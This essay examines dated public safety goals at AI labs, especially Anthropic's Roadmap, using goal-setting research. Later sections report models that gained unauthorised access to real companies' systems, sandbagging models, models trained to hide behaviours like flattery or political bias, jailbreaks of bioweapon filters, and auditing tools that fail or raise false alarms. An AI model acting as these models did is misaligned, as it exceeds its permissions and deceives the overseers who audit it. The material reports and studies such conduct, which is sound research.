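The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who studied goal setting for decades, recommend specific and difficult goals over vague ones such as "do your best". In one of Latham's early studies, described by the Association for Psychological Science, loggers who were told to cut down a set number of trees outperformed loggers who were just told to do their best. Latham thought the number had turned a meaningless task into a game. But loggers already know how to fell a tree and can count the trees at the end of the day, whereas researchers trying to align a superintelligence don't yet know how to do it and can't measure their progress so easily.

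A much larger body of evidence points the same way. Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017) reviewed 141 papers based on randomized trials in *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change*. They concluded that goals work best when they are difficult but achievable, which agrees with Karnofsky, and when people set them publicly and as a group. The trials were about changing people's behaviour, and most of the comparisons between kinds of goal are probably between different studies, so something else about those studies could explain the differences.

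Reporting progress also seems to help. Harkin and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, combined 138 randomized studies with 19,951 participants and found that people who monitored their progress were more likely to reach their goals. The effects were larger when people reported their results or made them public. If this carries over to companies, regular updates may do as much for a goal as announcing it.

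The best-known experiments on deadlines are in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In one, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to write three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other class chose their own deadlines and lost 1% of the grade for each day they were late. Setting all three deadlines on the last day would have given them the most time, but only 12 of them did so.

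In Ariely and Wertenbroch's study, the class with imposed deadlines averaged 88.76 on its papers, against 85.67 for the class that set its own. Students who spaced their own deadlines evenly did almost as well as those with imposed deadlines, which suggests that the timing mattered more than who chose it. But the researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, so the classes may have differed in some other way.

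Their second experiment was better controlled. They paid 60 people to proofread three texts, each with 100 planted mistakes. Participants earned 10 cents for each mistake they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. People who had to hand in one text a week found the most mistakes, followed by those who set their own deadlines, then those with a single deadline after three weeks. On this evidence, OpenAI should have published interim milestones instead of one date four years away.

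However, the proofreading result did not replicate. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the experiment with preregistered methods, 124 participants and twice the pay. The three groups did not differ significantly in mistakes found, days late or money earned. Many participants never finished. Even the group with weekly deadlines, which submitted the most work, handed in only 52% of its texts, whereas everyone in the original experiment seems to have completed all three texts.

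Hyndman and Bisin did not have the original instructions, because Ariely no longer had them, and they moved the task online. Those changes could explain part of the difference. But a nearly identical experiment they had run a year earlier, with 120 people, gave virtually the same results. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original, published the replication in August 2026.

Some other experiments have found that deadlines do harm. In one that Hyndman and Bisin describe, Burger and colleagues offered students $95 to study for 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks. More than 60% of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to complete roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. With the weekly deadlines, a student who fell behind in the second week could not catch up later.

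Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found that students were keen to set themselves deadlines, but that the deadlines did not appear to increase the number of tasks they completed. In the final version, published in 2020, they reported that people with deadlines did worse. They attributed this to participants putting off the work until the deadline was near and then finding that they had misjudged how hard it was. Researchers could easily make the same mistake, since they know less than students do about how long their work will take.

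Hyndman and Bisin think interim deadlines make people finish earlier but don't improve their performance. Getting the same result a few months sooner would be valuable to a safety team trying to finish before the company releases a more powerful model.

These experiments mostly test whether a deadline can stop one person from procrastinating. OpenAI's researchers, however, could not get enough chips. None of the proofreaders had to persuade another department to lend them equipment or had a boss who wanted them to work on something else. The experiments give good reason to doubt that dates make individuals work better, but they barely test the claim that a public target changes what a company's other departments are willing to do.

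### Can an announcement make people work less?

Announcing a goal might give people some of the satisfaction of achieving it. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, tested this idea in four small experiments on German students. In the first, 49 psychology students wrote down what they intended to study over the next week. An experimenter read half of the intentions and told the other students that she would throw their page away. A week later, students whose intentions went unread reported having acted on them on 2.70 days on average, compared with 1.92 days for the others.

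The next two experiments measured what students did rather than asking them about it. Law students who had said they would make the most of educational opportunities were given 45 minutes for practice cases, plus time to finish the case they were on. They worked for about 42 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their stated intention and about 46 minutes otherwise. In the third experiment, students who strongly wanted to become clinical psychologists watched a therapy video for 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their intention to study such videos and 39 minutes if she had not. Students less committed to that career watched for about the same time either way.

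Gollwitzer and colleagues attribute the effect to identity. When other people notice that someone intends to do a lawyer's work, that person already feels a little more like a lawyer and has less need to do the work. In their fourth experiment, 24 law students rated how much they felt like jurists, and those who had told a group about their intentions gave higher ratings. A similar thing could happen to researchers praised for joining the team that will solve alignment, especially if they care a great deal about being that sort of person.

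The evidence for this is thin. The samples were small, some results only just reached statistical significance, and the first experiment relied on what students remembered. In the blog post *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, the researcher Glessmer (2025) looked for later work on the question and found related studies but no clear answer.

The students also had no reason to fear failure, because the experimenter read their intentions but never asked them to explain themselves, and goals such as taking reading assignments more seriously are hard to check. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested that people might escape the effect if they set specific standards that an audience could verify, or felt more accountable to that audience. A company that publishes a goal with a date and later reports on it meets both conditions, while one that announces a grand ambition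 and never mentions it again is more like the students.

### Can anyone schedule research?

Many researchers would object that none of this applies to them, because nobody can schedule a discovery. They are right about discovery goals, where no one yet knows whether a working method exists. The last year of Leike's plan at OpenAI depended on such a discovery. More staff and urgency might have helped his team search, but could not have guaranteed that there was a method to find by July 2027. Karnofsky similarly says that much of the work on preventing powerful AI systems from seeking power against people's wishes is exploratory, and that it is very hard to predict whether it will succeed.

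The objection is much weaker for engineering goals, where people know roughly what to build and mainly need time, money and cooperation. Most of the jailbreak work that Karnofsky describes was like this. Agreeing on customer exemptions and getting a partner company to run the same filters didn't require a scientific breakthrough.

The two kinds often occur in the same project. Anthropic's researchers had to invent the classifiers before its engineers could install them, and nobody could have been sure in 2023 that the classifiers would work as well as they did. The researchers worked on that problem instead of another because of the target, though they still couldn't know when they would succeed. This is a smaller benefit than speed, and it brings the danger that researchers will choose whatever is easiest to measure.

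An organization can still put dates on parts of a discovery project. It can promise to have a certain number of people working on a question by March, or to publish what they have learned by December, whether or not they have found the answer. According to the management website Think Insights, Locke and Latham advise setting a learning goal before a performance goal when a task is unfamiliar or complex.

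One of the Roadmap's projects was to find out whether Anthropic could do its research on isolated networks, which would make its models much harder to steal. By May 2026, early discussions had made Anthropic sceptical that this was feasible within one or two years. It kept the first phase anyway, hoping to reach a more confident view. It moved the target date from 15 May to 30 September because it had decided that the same people could improve safety more by working on other security measures first.

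## Can outsiders hold an organization to its dates?

Outsiders can only partly hold an organization to its dates. They have to notice the date, be able to tell whether the organization met it, and have some way to impose consequences for a miss. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a good test because several of its goals have already fallen due. Its dates are easy to notice, and anyone can check the goals that end in a public document. For the rest, outsiders depend on Anthropic's own grades, and they have little power to punish a miss.

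Outsiders can hold an organization to its dates only if they notice the commitment, can check whether it was kept, and are willing to criticize the organization if it wasn't. Reporters noticed OpenAI's compute pledge and were willing to criticize the company over it. But OpenAI published no figures, so reporters had to rely on anonymous staff to learn whether it had kept the pledge.

### What Anthropic promised

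Anthropic created the Roadmap when it stopped promising to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what its competitors did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Roadmap therefore lists only targets that Anthropic expects to achieve by itself. In announcing the change, Anthropic called these targets "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and said it had borrowed the approach from the transparency laws it supports.

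Anthropic has promised to report whether it achieves each goal in its Roadmap, but not to achieve them. It has also promised to keep past versions of the Roadmap available. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Each report must cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals Anthropic failed to meet.

thezvi thinks that gives up too much. The old safety levels were valuable to outsiders because they required Anthropic to do what it had agreed to do even if it became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so outsiders have to rely on trust.

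Williams and Freund, who analysed the change for the AI governance research organization GovAI, see a benefit that this criticism leaves out. They point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had never explained in detail how it would reach the stricter levels. ASL-4 was largely undefined, so outsiders could not have said in 2025 whether the company was on track for it. Now they can at least ask whether Anthropic has built a particular prototype by 30 September. A precise goal may be easier to enforce than a vague promise, even if the promise is firmer.

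Some of the goals are also firmer than others. Several appear again in the main policy, in a column that gives Anthropic's plans for when AI can automate the work of large research teams. There Anthropic writes that it "will" build the central records and the jailbreak-finding method, and a footnote describes the column as a summary of commitments. Williams and Freund read it as a commitment to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals. On that reading, Anthropic could try to reach one of these goals and fail without breaking its word, but it could not simply drop the goal.

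### The record since February 2026

Anthropic lists each change to the Roadmap with its date, and has a separate archive with the old wording of goals it has finished, revised or dropped. The table combines the list and the archive. It has more rows than Anthropic has goals because Anthropic counts the launch of its "moonshot" security projects and the two projects themselves as one goal.

| Goal | Set in 2026 | First date | Changed date | Outcome at the October update | Who judged it |
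|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three moonshot security projects | February | 1 April 2026 | None | Recorded as complete on 2 April | Anthropic |
| Write an internal report on data retention | February | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic decided on 5 May not to set a follow-up goal | Anthropic |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | February | 1 July 2026 | None | Recorded as complete on 8 July | Anthropic |
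| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its constitution | February | 1 October 2026 | None, but new wording on 10 July | Retired on 19 October | Anthropic |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October | Anthropic |
| Automate investigations of attacks | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Keep central records of AI development and have AI analyse them | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
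| Strengthen internal security across the board | February | 1 July 2027 | None, but wider scope from 19 October | Open | Nobody yet |
| Finish the first phase of a study of extreme security, including isolated networks | April | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in substance | Anthropic |
| Build a prototype of provable inference | April | 30 September 2026 | None | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic "in full" | Anthropic |
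| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | October | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Publish a framework for targeting the pace of AI development, or reasons against one | October | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |

Anyone who visits the page can see all this, so a goal cannot easily disappear. There is also an independent copy of six of the dates, which thezvi listed in a blog post soon after the Roadmap came out. Three of the six goals are still open, and their dates have not changed.

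In its latest update, dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic still listed the proposal on embedded evaluators, due on 15 December, as open. That proposal will be the first test of the goals set in October.

The record has small flaws. On 29 July, Anthropic corrected a typing error on the page, which had given the date for the isolated-network study as 15 September instead of 30 September. It also promised to report whether it had met its goals but didn't say how soon. Its two moonshot projects were due on 30 September and its alignment goal on 1 October, but it didn't publish the results until 19 October. A delay of less than three weeks is minor, but a company that had missed a date could wait until it had better news to announce alongside the miss. Anthropic published these results in the same update as its early success on jailbreaks.

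### When can an outsider check the result?

The policy goal was the easiest to check. In February Anthropic said it would share ambitious proposals for managing industry AI risks "globally", with requirements that become stricter as the risks grow. The resulting Advanced AI Framework is dated June 2026, before the 1 July deadline. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the proposals range from transparency and independent evaluation to giving governments authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. This range matches the increasingly strict requirements Anthropic had described.

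The framework matches the goal less closely on the word "globally". Anthropic (2026) wrote in it that it had the US federal government primarily in mind, that many of the principles apply more widely, and that other countries would need to adapt the recommendations. Someone could reasonably call the goal met or only mostly met. Outsiders are in a good position to argue either view because they can read the framework themselves.

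The data-retention goal was at the other extreme. Anthropic lets some customers have none of their conversations stored, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. The company said it would write an internal report on how better rules could improve its safeguards, and it records that it finished on 29 March, three days early. Outsiders can't see whether the report was thorough, or even whether it exists. Anthropic did announce its decision not to set a new goal, within the six weeks it had allowed itself.

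The jailbreak goal falls in between, because Anthropic published numbers but not the evidence behind them. Its staff built an automated system for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own product to find its weaknesses. They compared it with the bug bounties that Anthropic ran on its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September 2026, in which participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions past three generations of the filters. Across the 24 combinations of question and filter, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

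That is a strong result if the comparison was fair, and Anthropic concluded that its findings were more substantial than the bounty's, as the goal required. But the company chose the questions and compared the answers itself, and it didn't explain in the update how it decided which of two jailbreaks was better. The original goal covered filters for chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only the biological filters. Anthropic plans a more detailed blog post, which could settle some of these doubts.

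Even if the automated system beats the bounty, it may also miss some jailbreaks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report that Anthropic published in August, thezvi (2026) concluded that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. Anthropic's report covered events up to 15 July, so the automated system may have closed the gap since. An outside institute could check by running the same comparison.

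### What "broadly achieved" covers

Two results from October show how much discretion a company has when it grades itself. One of the moonshot projects was to explore how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with its computers cut off from outside networks and equally strict physical protections. The first phase was supposed to produce an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

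Anthropic reported in October that it had built prototype environments and an inventory of the controls needed, and that it had gone further than promised by starting to use some of the controls. But it had not focused on the physical security controls, "in favor of other work". The update describes prototypes for testing how much the measures would reduce productivity, but it doesn't mention a finished analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic concluded that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. The status line in the archive reads only "Completed September 30, 2026", so anyone who reads nothing else will miss the qualification.

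The other project was provable inference, the method for tracing a model's outputs to one set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that works on its live systems, and in the process started signing all of its internal traffic of model outputs. The signing has already caught one rare and harmless fault. The company then renamed the method "inference verification" because the old name suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary. The new name may well be more accurate, but "provably" was part of the original goal, and only an expert with access to the prototype could say whether that word fits the finished version.

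The alignment goal got a harsher label, though its result was about as mixed. The goal concerned Claude's constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The company had planned to keep the public version up to date, check its training data against the constitution, and test whether its models follow it. It also planned to red-team its own case that the models are aligned, for example by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its tests catch them.

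By its own account, Anthropic kept the constitution current and made interpretability an important part of its tests. It checked samples of the training data, found nothing its other reviews had missed, and stopped checking routinely. A later rerun found nothing either. Anthropic did the red-teaming and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

Anthropic could plausibly have called this goal broadly achieved as well, but it retired the goal instead. That counts against the suspicion that a company grading itself will always choose the most flattering word. It also left the Roadmap with no alignment goal except a plan to keep updating the public constitution. On the same page, Anthropic still says it expects to have achieved systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate large research teams. A successor to the retired goal may yet appear, since Anthropic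 says it will publish more of its thinking and it took more than three months to replace its policy goal.

### The confidence ratings

Anthropic gave confidence levels for several of the February goals, which let outsiders judge the company's forecasts as well as its results. It was highly confident that it would start the moonshot projects and finish the data-retention report, and it did both. It was only moderately confident that it would finish the jailbreak method, which it did nearly three months early.

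The ratings for the alignment tests fared worse. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. The interpretability work went well, according to the October update. The shortfall was in red-teaming, which seems to be one of the high-confidence parts, although Anthropic had warned that it would need to do more. A handful of ratings is too few to show whether Anthropic is good at predicting its own work. But if it keeps publishing them for every goal, after a few years outsiders could check whether it met a larger share of its high-confidence goals than of its moderate-confidence ones. They would not need to see secret documents, but they would still depend on Anthropic's judgment of which goals it had met.

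### Can outsiders enforce the rule against weakening goals?

Anthropic's rule against weakening a goal merely because the company can't meet it is sensible. The company can still abandon work it has come to think is pointless, but it wouldn't really have goals if it could revise them whenever it fell behind.

The rule is hard to apply because it depends on motive. Anthropic said it postponed its isolated-network study to prioritize other work, which the rule permits. But organizations usually fail to execute because they put their people on something else, so they can truthfully describe almost any delay as a decision about priorities. Outsiders cannot tell whether the team would have met the original date.

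Some details make Anthropic's explanation easier to believe. It announced the change ten days before the deadline. Also, despite its doubts about isolation in May, by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future.

A change to the constitution goal is harder to classify. In February Anthropic said it would update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the updated constitution. The 90 days now start later, because a company can revise its principles months before it deploys a model trained on them. There is a good case for the change, since the public can learn little about how Claude behaves from a draft that no model was trained on. But it also gives Anthropic more time, and the company called it a clarification. Outsiders can see the change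 only because the archive keeps both versions.

Anthropic's largest security goal, to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027, is open to the same kind of doubt. Anthropic gives no percentage. In October it added the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platforms to the list. The longer list makes the goal more ambitious if Anthropic has to do more in total, but it could also let the company skip more of the original items and still complete a strong majority.

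### Why some of the evidence is secret

Anthropic redacts parts of the public Roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers how its defences work. The second reason is hard to dispute, since a full public list of security weaknesses with dates for fixing them would be very useful to a thief. Secrecy therefore tends to be greatest for security, where outsiders would most like to know whether the company is on schedule.

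A trusted reviewer who could read the secret material would solve much of this problem. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in Anthropic, and income that doesn't depend entirely on companies like it. It also excludes close relatives and romantic partners of Anthropic's staff. But Anthropic designed this review for its Risk Reports, not for the Roadmap. The review is required only if a report both covers a model that Anthropic considers able to fully automate or dramatically speed up large research teams and is, in the judgment of the company or its governing bodies, significantly redacted.

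Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic says the review covers procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that Anthropic failed to publish an update on a goal, but wouldn't be asked whether the jailbreak system was better than the bounty hunters. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was out by July, still has sections on the Roadmap and on external review.

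Williams and Freund said that under this arrangement Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". They accepted that few organizations could do the job, but thought Anthropic could help create some by committing to work with them. They also wanted firmer promises behind the Roadmap, such as minimum staffing or spending for each safety goal. Outsiders could more easily check a budget than a research result, and the failure of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that the budget is the most vulnerable part of a public goal.

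They still ended up viewing the new policy more favorably than they had at first, partly because of the Roadmap. They made this assessment in March 2026, before most of the goals were due.

### What outside reviewers have found

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in an organization's evidence, as the nonprofit METR did with Anthropic's first Risk Report. Anthropic published the report in February, before it was obliged to seek external review. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on the risks from AI that automates research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how its models were being used, and METR thought the results gave little information about the overall level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, its questions and how they were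 framed, and noted its own earlier finding that people answer such surveys unreliably.

METR published an original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The criticism visibly affected the document, which a press article complaining about vague goals probably would not have done. Although METR was reviewing a claim about risk rather than a Roadmap goal, "our internal findings are more substantial" and "we broadly achieved this" are both a company's summary of evidence that others mostly can't see. METR disagreed with the company about how much the evidence proved in the one section of a Risk Report it examined closely, which is a good reason not to treat the Roadmap's grades as settled.

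The August Risk Report gives a more favourable picture of Anthropic's candour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. It also raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models from very low in February to low.

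thezvi, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, admitted to having been wrong about them, because Anthropic had revealed embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. This praise came with a condition, that the company was not silently leaving out the worst of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, could have asked for an external review of the August report and had not.

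The filter failure also shows how little outsiders can detect on their own. Anthropic publicly described its protections against biological weapons while a large stream of traffic was bypassing some of them, and its own staff did not notice for most of a year. An organization can therefore assess itself honestly and still be wrong. An outside reviewer might also have missed the gap, but would not have shared the company's assumptions about which systems were covered.

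### Does anyone punish a missed target?

Even when outsiders notice a missed date and can prove it, they can hold the organization to it only if someone cares. The best evidence on this comes from climate policy, where thousands of companies have set dated public targets. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*), Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) failed, and another 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared, so nobody could tell from the companies' reporting whether they had succeeded.

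The researchers detected no penalty for companies that missed their targets. Share prices did not react significantly, and the tone of press coverage, environmental ratings and the number of environmental proposals from shareholders did not change significantly. Press coverage and ratings had improved, however, when companies first announced the targets.

In the climate study, more than three times as many companies let their targets lapse as openly missed them, so lapsed targets matter as much as missed ones. Anthropic's archive is a good defence against silent lapses, because an abandoned goal stays on a public page with its original date and the company's explanation. The retired alignment goal would be hard to fit into the study's categories, since Anthropic neither said it had missed the goal nor let it disappear.

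AI companies may get more attention than companies with emissions targets. A journalist would struggle to follow a thousand emissions targets, but only a few labs publish dated safety goals, and a small group of committed critics reads everything they release. In 2020 the pandemic also dominated the news and cut many companies' emissions without any effort on their part, which may have made both success and failure seem less meaningful. And 88 failures is a fairly small sample for detecting a modest penalty. But these differences mostly affect whether people notice, and none of them is evidence that customers or investors would behave differently once they knew.

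In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) broke these commitments into specific items and scored each company on its published evidence of meeting them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

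A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, so a lab with excellent security that it never described would get nothing. Outsiders trying to enforce a promise, though, can't tell that lab from one that failed to keep its promise. The scoring also shows that outsiders can grade vague promises if they write the marking scheme themselves. The companies can then dispute the scheme, which they could hardly do with a test they had published in advance. OpenAI ranked first, but the scores don't cover its promise of 20% of its compute to superintelligence alignment, which was not one of the White House commitments.

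Wang and colleagues measured compliance but not the consequences of breaking promises. Companies vary widely in how well they can document that they kept their promises, and in the one field where researchers have looked for penalties on a large scale, they found none. So a lab that carefully met its dates could gain little over one that didn't.

### Who could make a miss costly?

Governments have the most power, but they mostly can't enforce Roadmap goals. California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses these requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so missing a Roadmap date would probably break no law. A government could still use the Roadmap to learn what a company considers feasible and then require it.

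Other companies could create pressure by publishing their own roadmaps. If three labs all had dated goals for the same security measure, a customer or a journalist could compare them without knowing much about security, and the slowest lab would have to explain itself. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's policy, and they hope that some will copy the Roadmap. They also worry that companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reporting.

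Employees may be the most effective enforcers, although they are not quite outsiders. Many of the staff who can read the unredacted Roadmap will know whether a team did what the company says it did. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Missing a goal would not be a breach, because the goals aren't commitments, but failing to report the miss would be. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. An employee who thought the company had been too generous in marking a goal complete could therefore say so, though probably without revealing the redacted details that would prove it.

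## Do deadlines push research toward what is easy to count?

A deadline can push research toward what is easy to count, although the clearest examples come from ordinary businesses rather than AI labs. Amodei's interpretability goal for 2027 is a good place to look for this problem in AI safety. Nobody can count all the problems in a real AI model, so researchers score their detection tools on test models with problems they planted themselves. Some tools that helped with planted problems did not help with behaviour that nobody had planted.

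### How the drift happens

An organization that sets a research deadline needs a test of whether it has succeeded. Researchers often can't directly measure the result they want, such as a model that never deceives its users, so they choose a proxy. The proxy may be sensible, since a tool that gets better at finding planted problems is probably getting better at finding others. But as the deadline approaches, managers ask about the score, and researchers put off work that won't affect it. Even if nobody cheats, the organization can end up improving the score at the expense of the result it wanted.

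In a hypothetical example, a lab says that by December it will have a detector that finds most of the problems in its models. The team builds 100 test models and plants one problem in each. The detector finds 60 of these problems in January and 90 by November. The lab then runs it on a new model that has 20 problems nobody planted. Five resemble the planted ones, and the detector finds four of those. The other 15 are of kinds the team never thought of, and it finds three. The detector has found 7 of the 20 problems, or 35%, so the lab has missed its target despite scoring 90% on the test models.

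The lab wouldn't know that its true detection rate was 35%, because working that out requires knowing about all 20 problems. The team would see a high score and seven real discoveries. Suppose that in November the team can either raise the score from 90% to 95% or try a risky new method that might find nine of the 15 unfamiliar problems instead of three. The new method could raise the true detection rate from 35% to 65%, but it wouldn't change the score that the lab is about to announce.

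Researchers chase benchmarks even without a deadline, but a deadline makes this more tempting because a riskier method may take longer than the time left. Karnofsky worries that limits on data transfer drew Anthropic's attention away from many duller security improvements, which would be a milder case of the same problem.

### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

Management researchers have argued about how often targets do this kind of damage. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) claimed that scholars had exaggerated the benefits of goals and neglected their side effects, including narrow attention, dishonesty, excessive risk-taking and less interest in the work itself. They thought managers should prescribe goals carefully, like a strong medicine.

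Ordóñez and colleagues give the example of the retailer Sears, which in the early 1990s set its car-repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour. Staff responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. In another example, which involved a deadline, Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be ready for 1970. Its managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car's fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Ordóñez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students told to correct a passage's grammar were more likely to overlook errors in its content than students told just to do their best.

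Locke and Latham replied the same year with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and reading the research selectively, when hundreds of studies had found that specific, difficult goals improve performance. They blamed the failures on badly chosen goals and weak controls, and said goal-setting researchers had already described the pitfalls.

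Locke and Latham are right that stories about Sears and Ford can't show how common such failures are. But most of the experiments that support them measure performance only on the task that the goal named, so they would miss much of the damage that worries Ordóñez and colleagues. For example, counting felled trees doesn't show what the loggers neglected. Relying on spotting side effects later is also a bad idea in AI safety. Sears's customers could complain about their bills, but a lab may get no complaint about a problem that its detector missed until the problem causes harm.

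### What would count as meeting Amodei's goal?

The goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei did not define any of those words.

The hardest word in the goal to measure is "most". A lab can say that a tool finds most of a model's problems only if it knows how many there are, and it knows that only for problems it planted. Anyone who tries to put a number on the goal will therefore end up using test models. The number also depends on what the lab counts as a problem. A tool could find 90 out of 100 problems, all of them harmless quirks, and miss the one tendency to deceive.

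In Amodei's goal for 2027, "reliably" could mean 60% of the time or 99%. A reliable tool should also raise few false alarms, since one that flagged every model would never miss a problem. His long-run hope is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He didn't say how much of that he expected by 2027, or whether interpretability had to find problems that other methods, such as carefully reading the model's answers, would miss.

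Even what counts as a problem can be unclear. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, four AI models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said the models were supposed to be in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. A scan for deceit or power-seeking might have found nothing wrong with the models, though the people whose systems they entered would call the intrusions a problem.

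The goal is due within weeks if "by 2027" means by the start of that year. If it means by the end, the tools might arrive after the systems that most need them, because Amodei wrote in the same essay that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Press coverage made the target sound bigger. Gülen quoted the goal accurately, but the headline was about wanting to "decode AI by 2027". Detecting most problems is a much smaller achievement than decoding AI, just as finding a tumour is a smaller achievement than understanding the whole body.

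### Tests with planted problems

The usual way to test detection is an auditing game, in which a red team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and a blue team tries to find it. Amodei described an early game in his essay, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the flaw. Amodei says some of them used interpretability productively, so he had a recent success in mind when he set the goal.

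By July 2025, AI could do some of the searching. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes tests in which an AI agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models. Seven out of ten is literally "most", but the result is poor evidence about interpretability because the agent did not look inside the models.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They tested whether a blue team could spot sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The red team produced five models, two of which were sandbaggers, and gave the models odd habits to confuse the investigators. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three innocent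 models. Flipping a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

The blue team's tools included probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also flagged models that weren't sandbagging, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and its score rose to two out of five. The most helpful method was training a model on a single correct answer and checking whether its performance jumped, which doesn't require understanding the model's internal workings. The game involved one blue team and a red team that was trying hard to fool it, so the result can't be used as a general detection rate. It does show that "reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as misses.

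*AuditBench* reports larger numbers. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from the same base model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right, which is generous.

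| What the investigator could use, besides ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | No | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many passages for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A second AI that prompts the model to write the user's side of a conversation | No | 53.2% |
| Summaries from a general-purpose auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

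The best tools did not look inside the model. Interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on the hardest group. The honesty adjustment hurt because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

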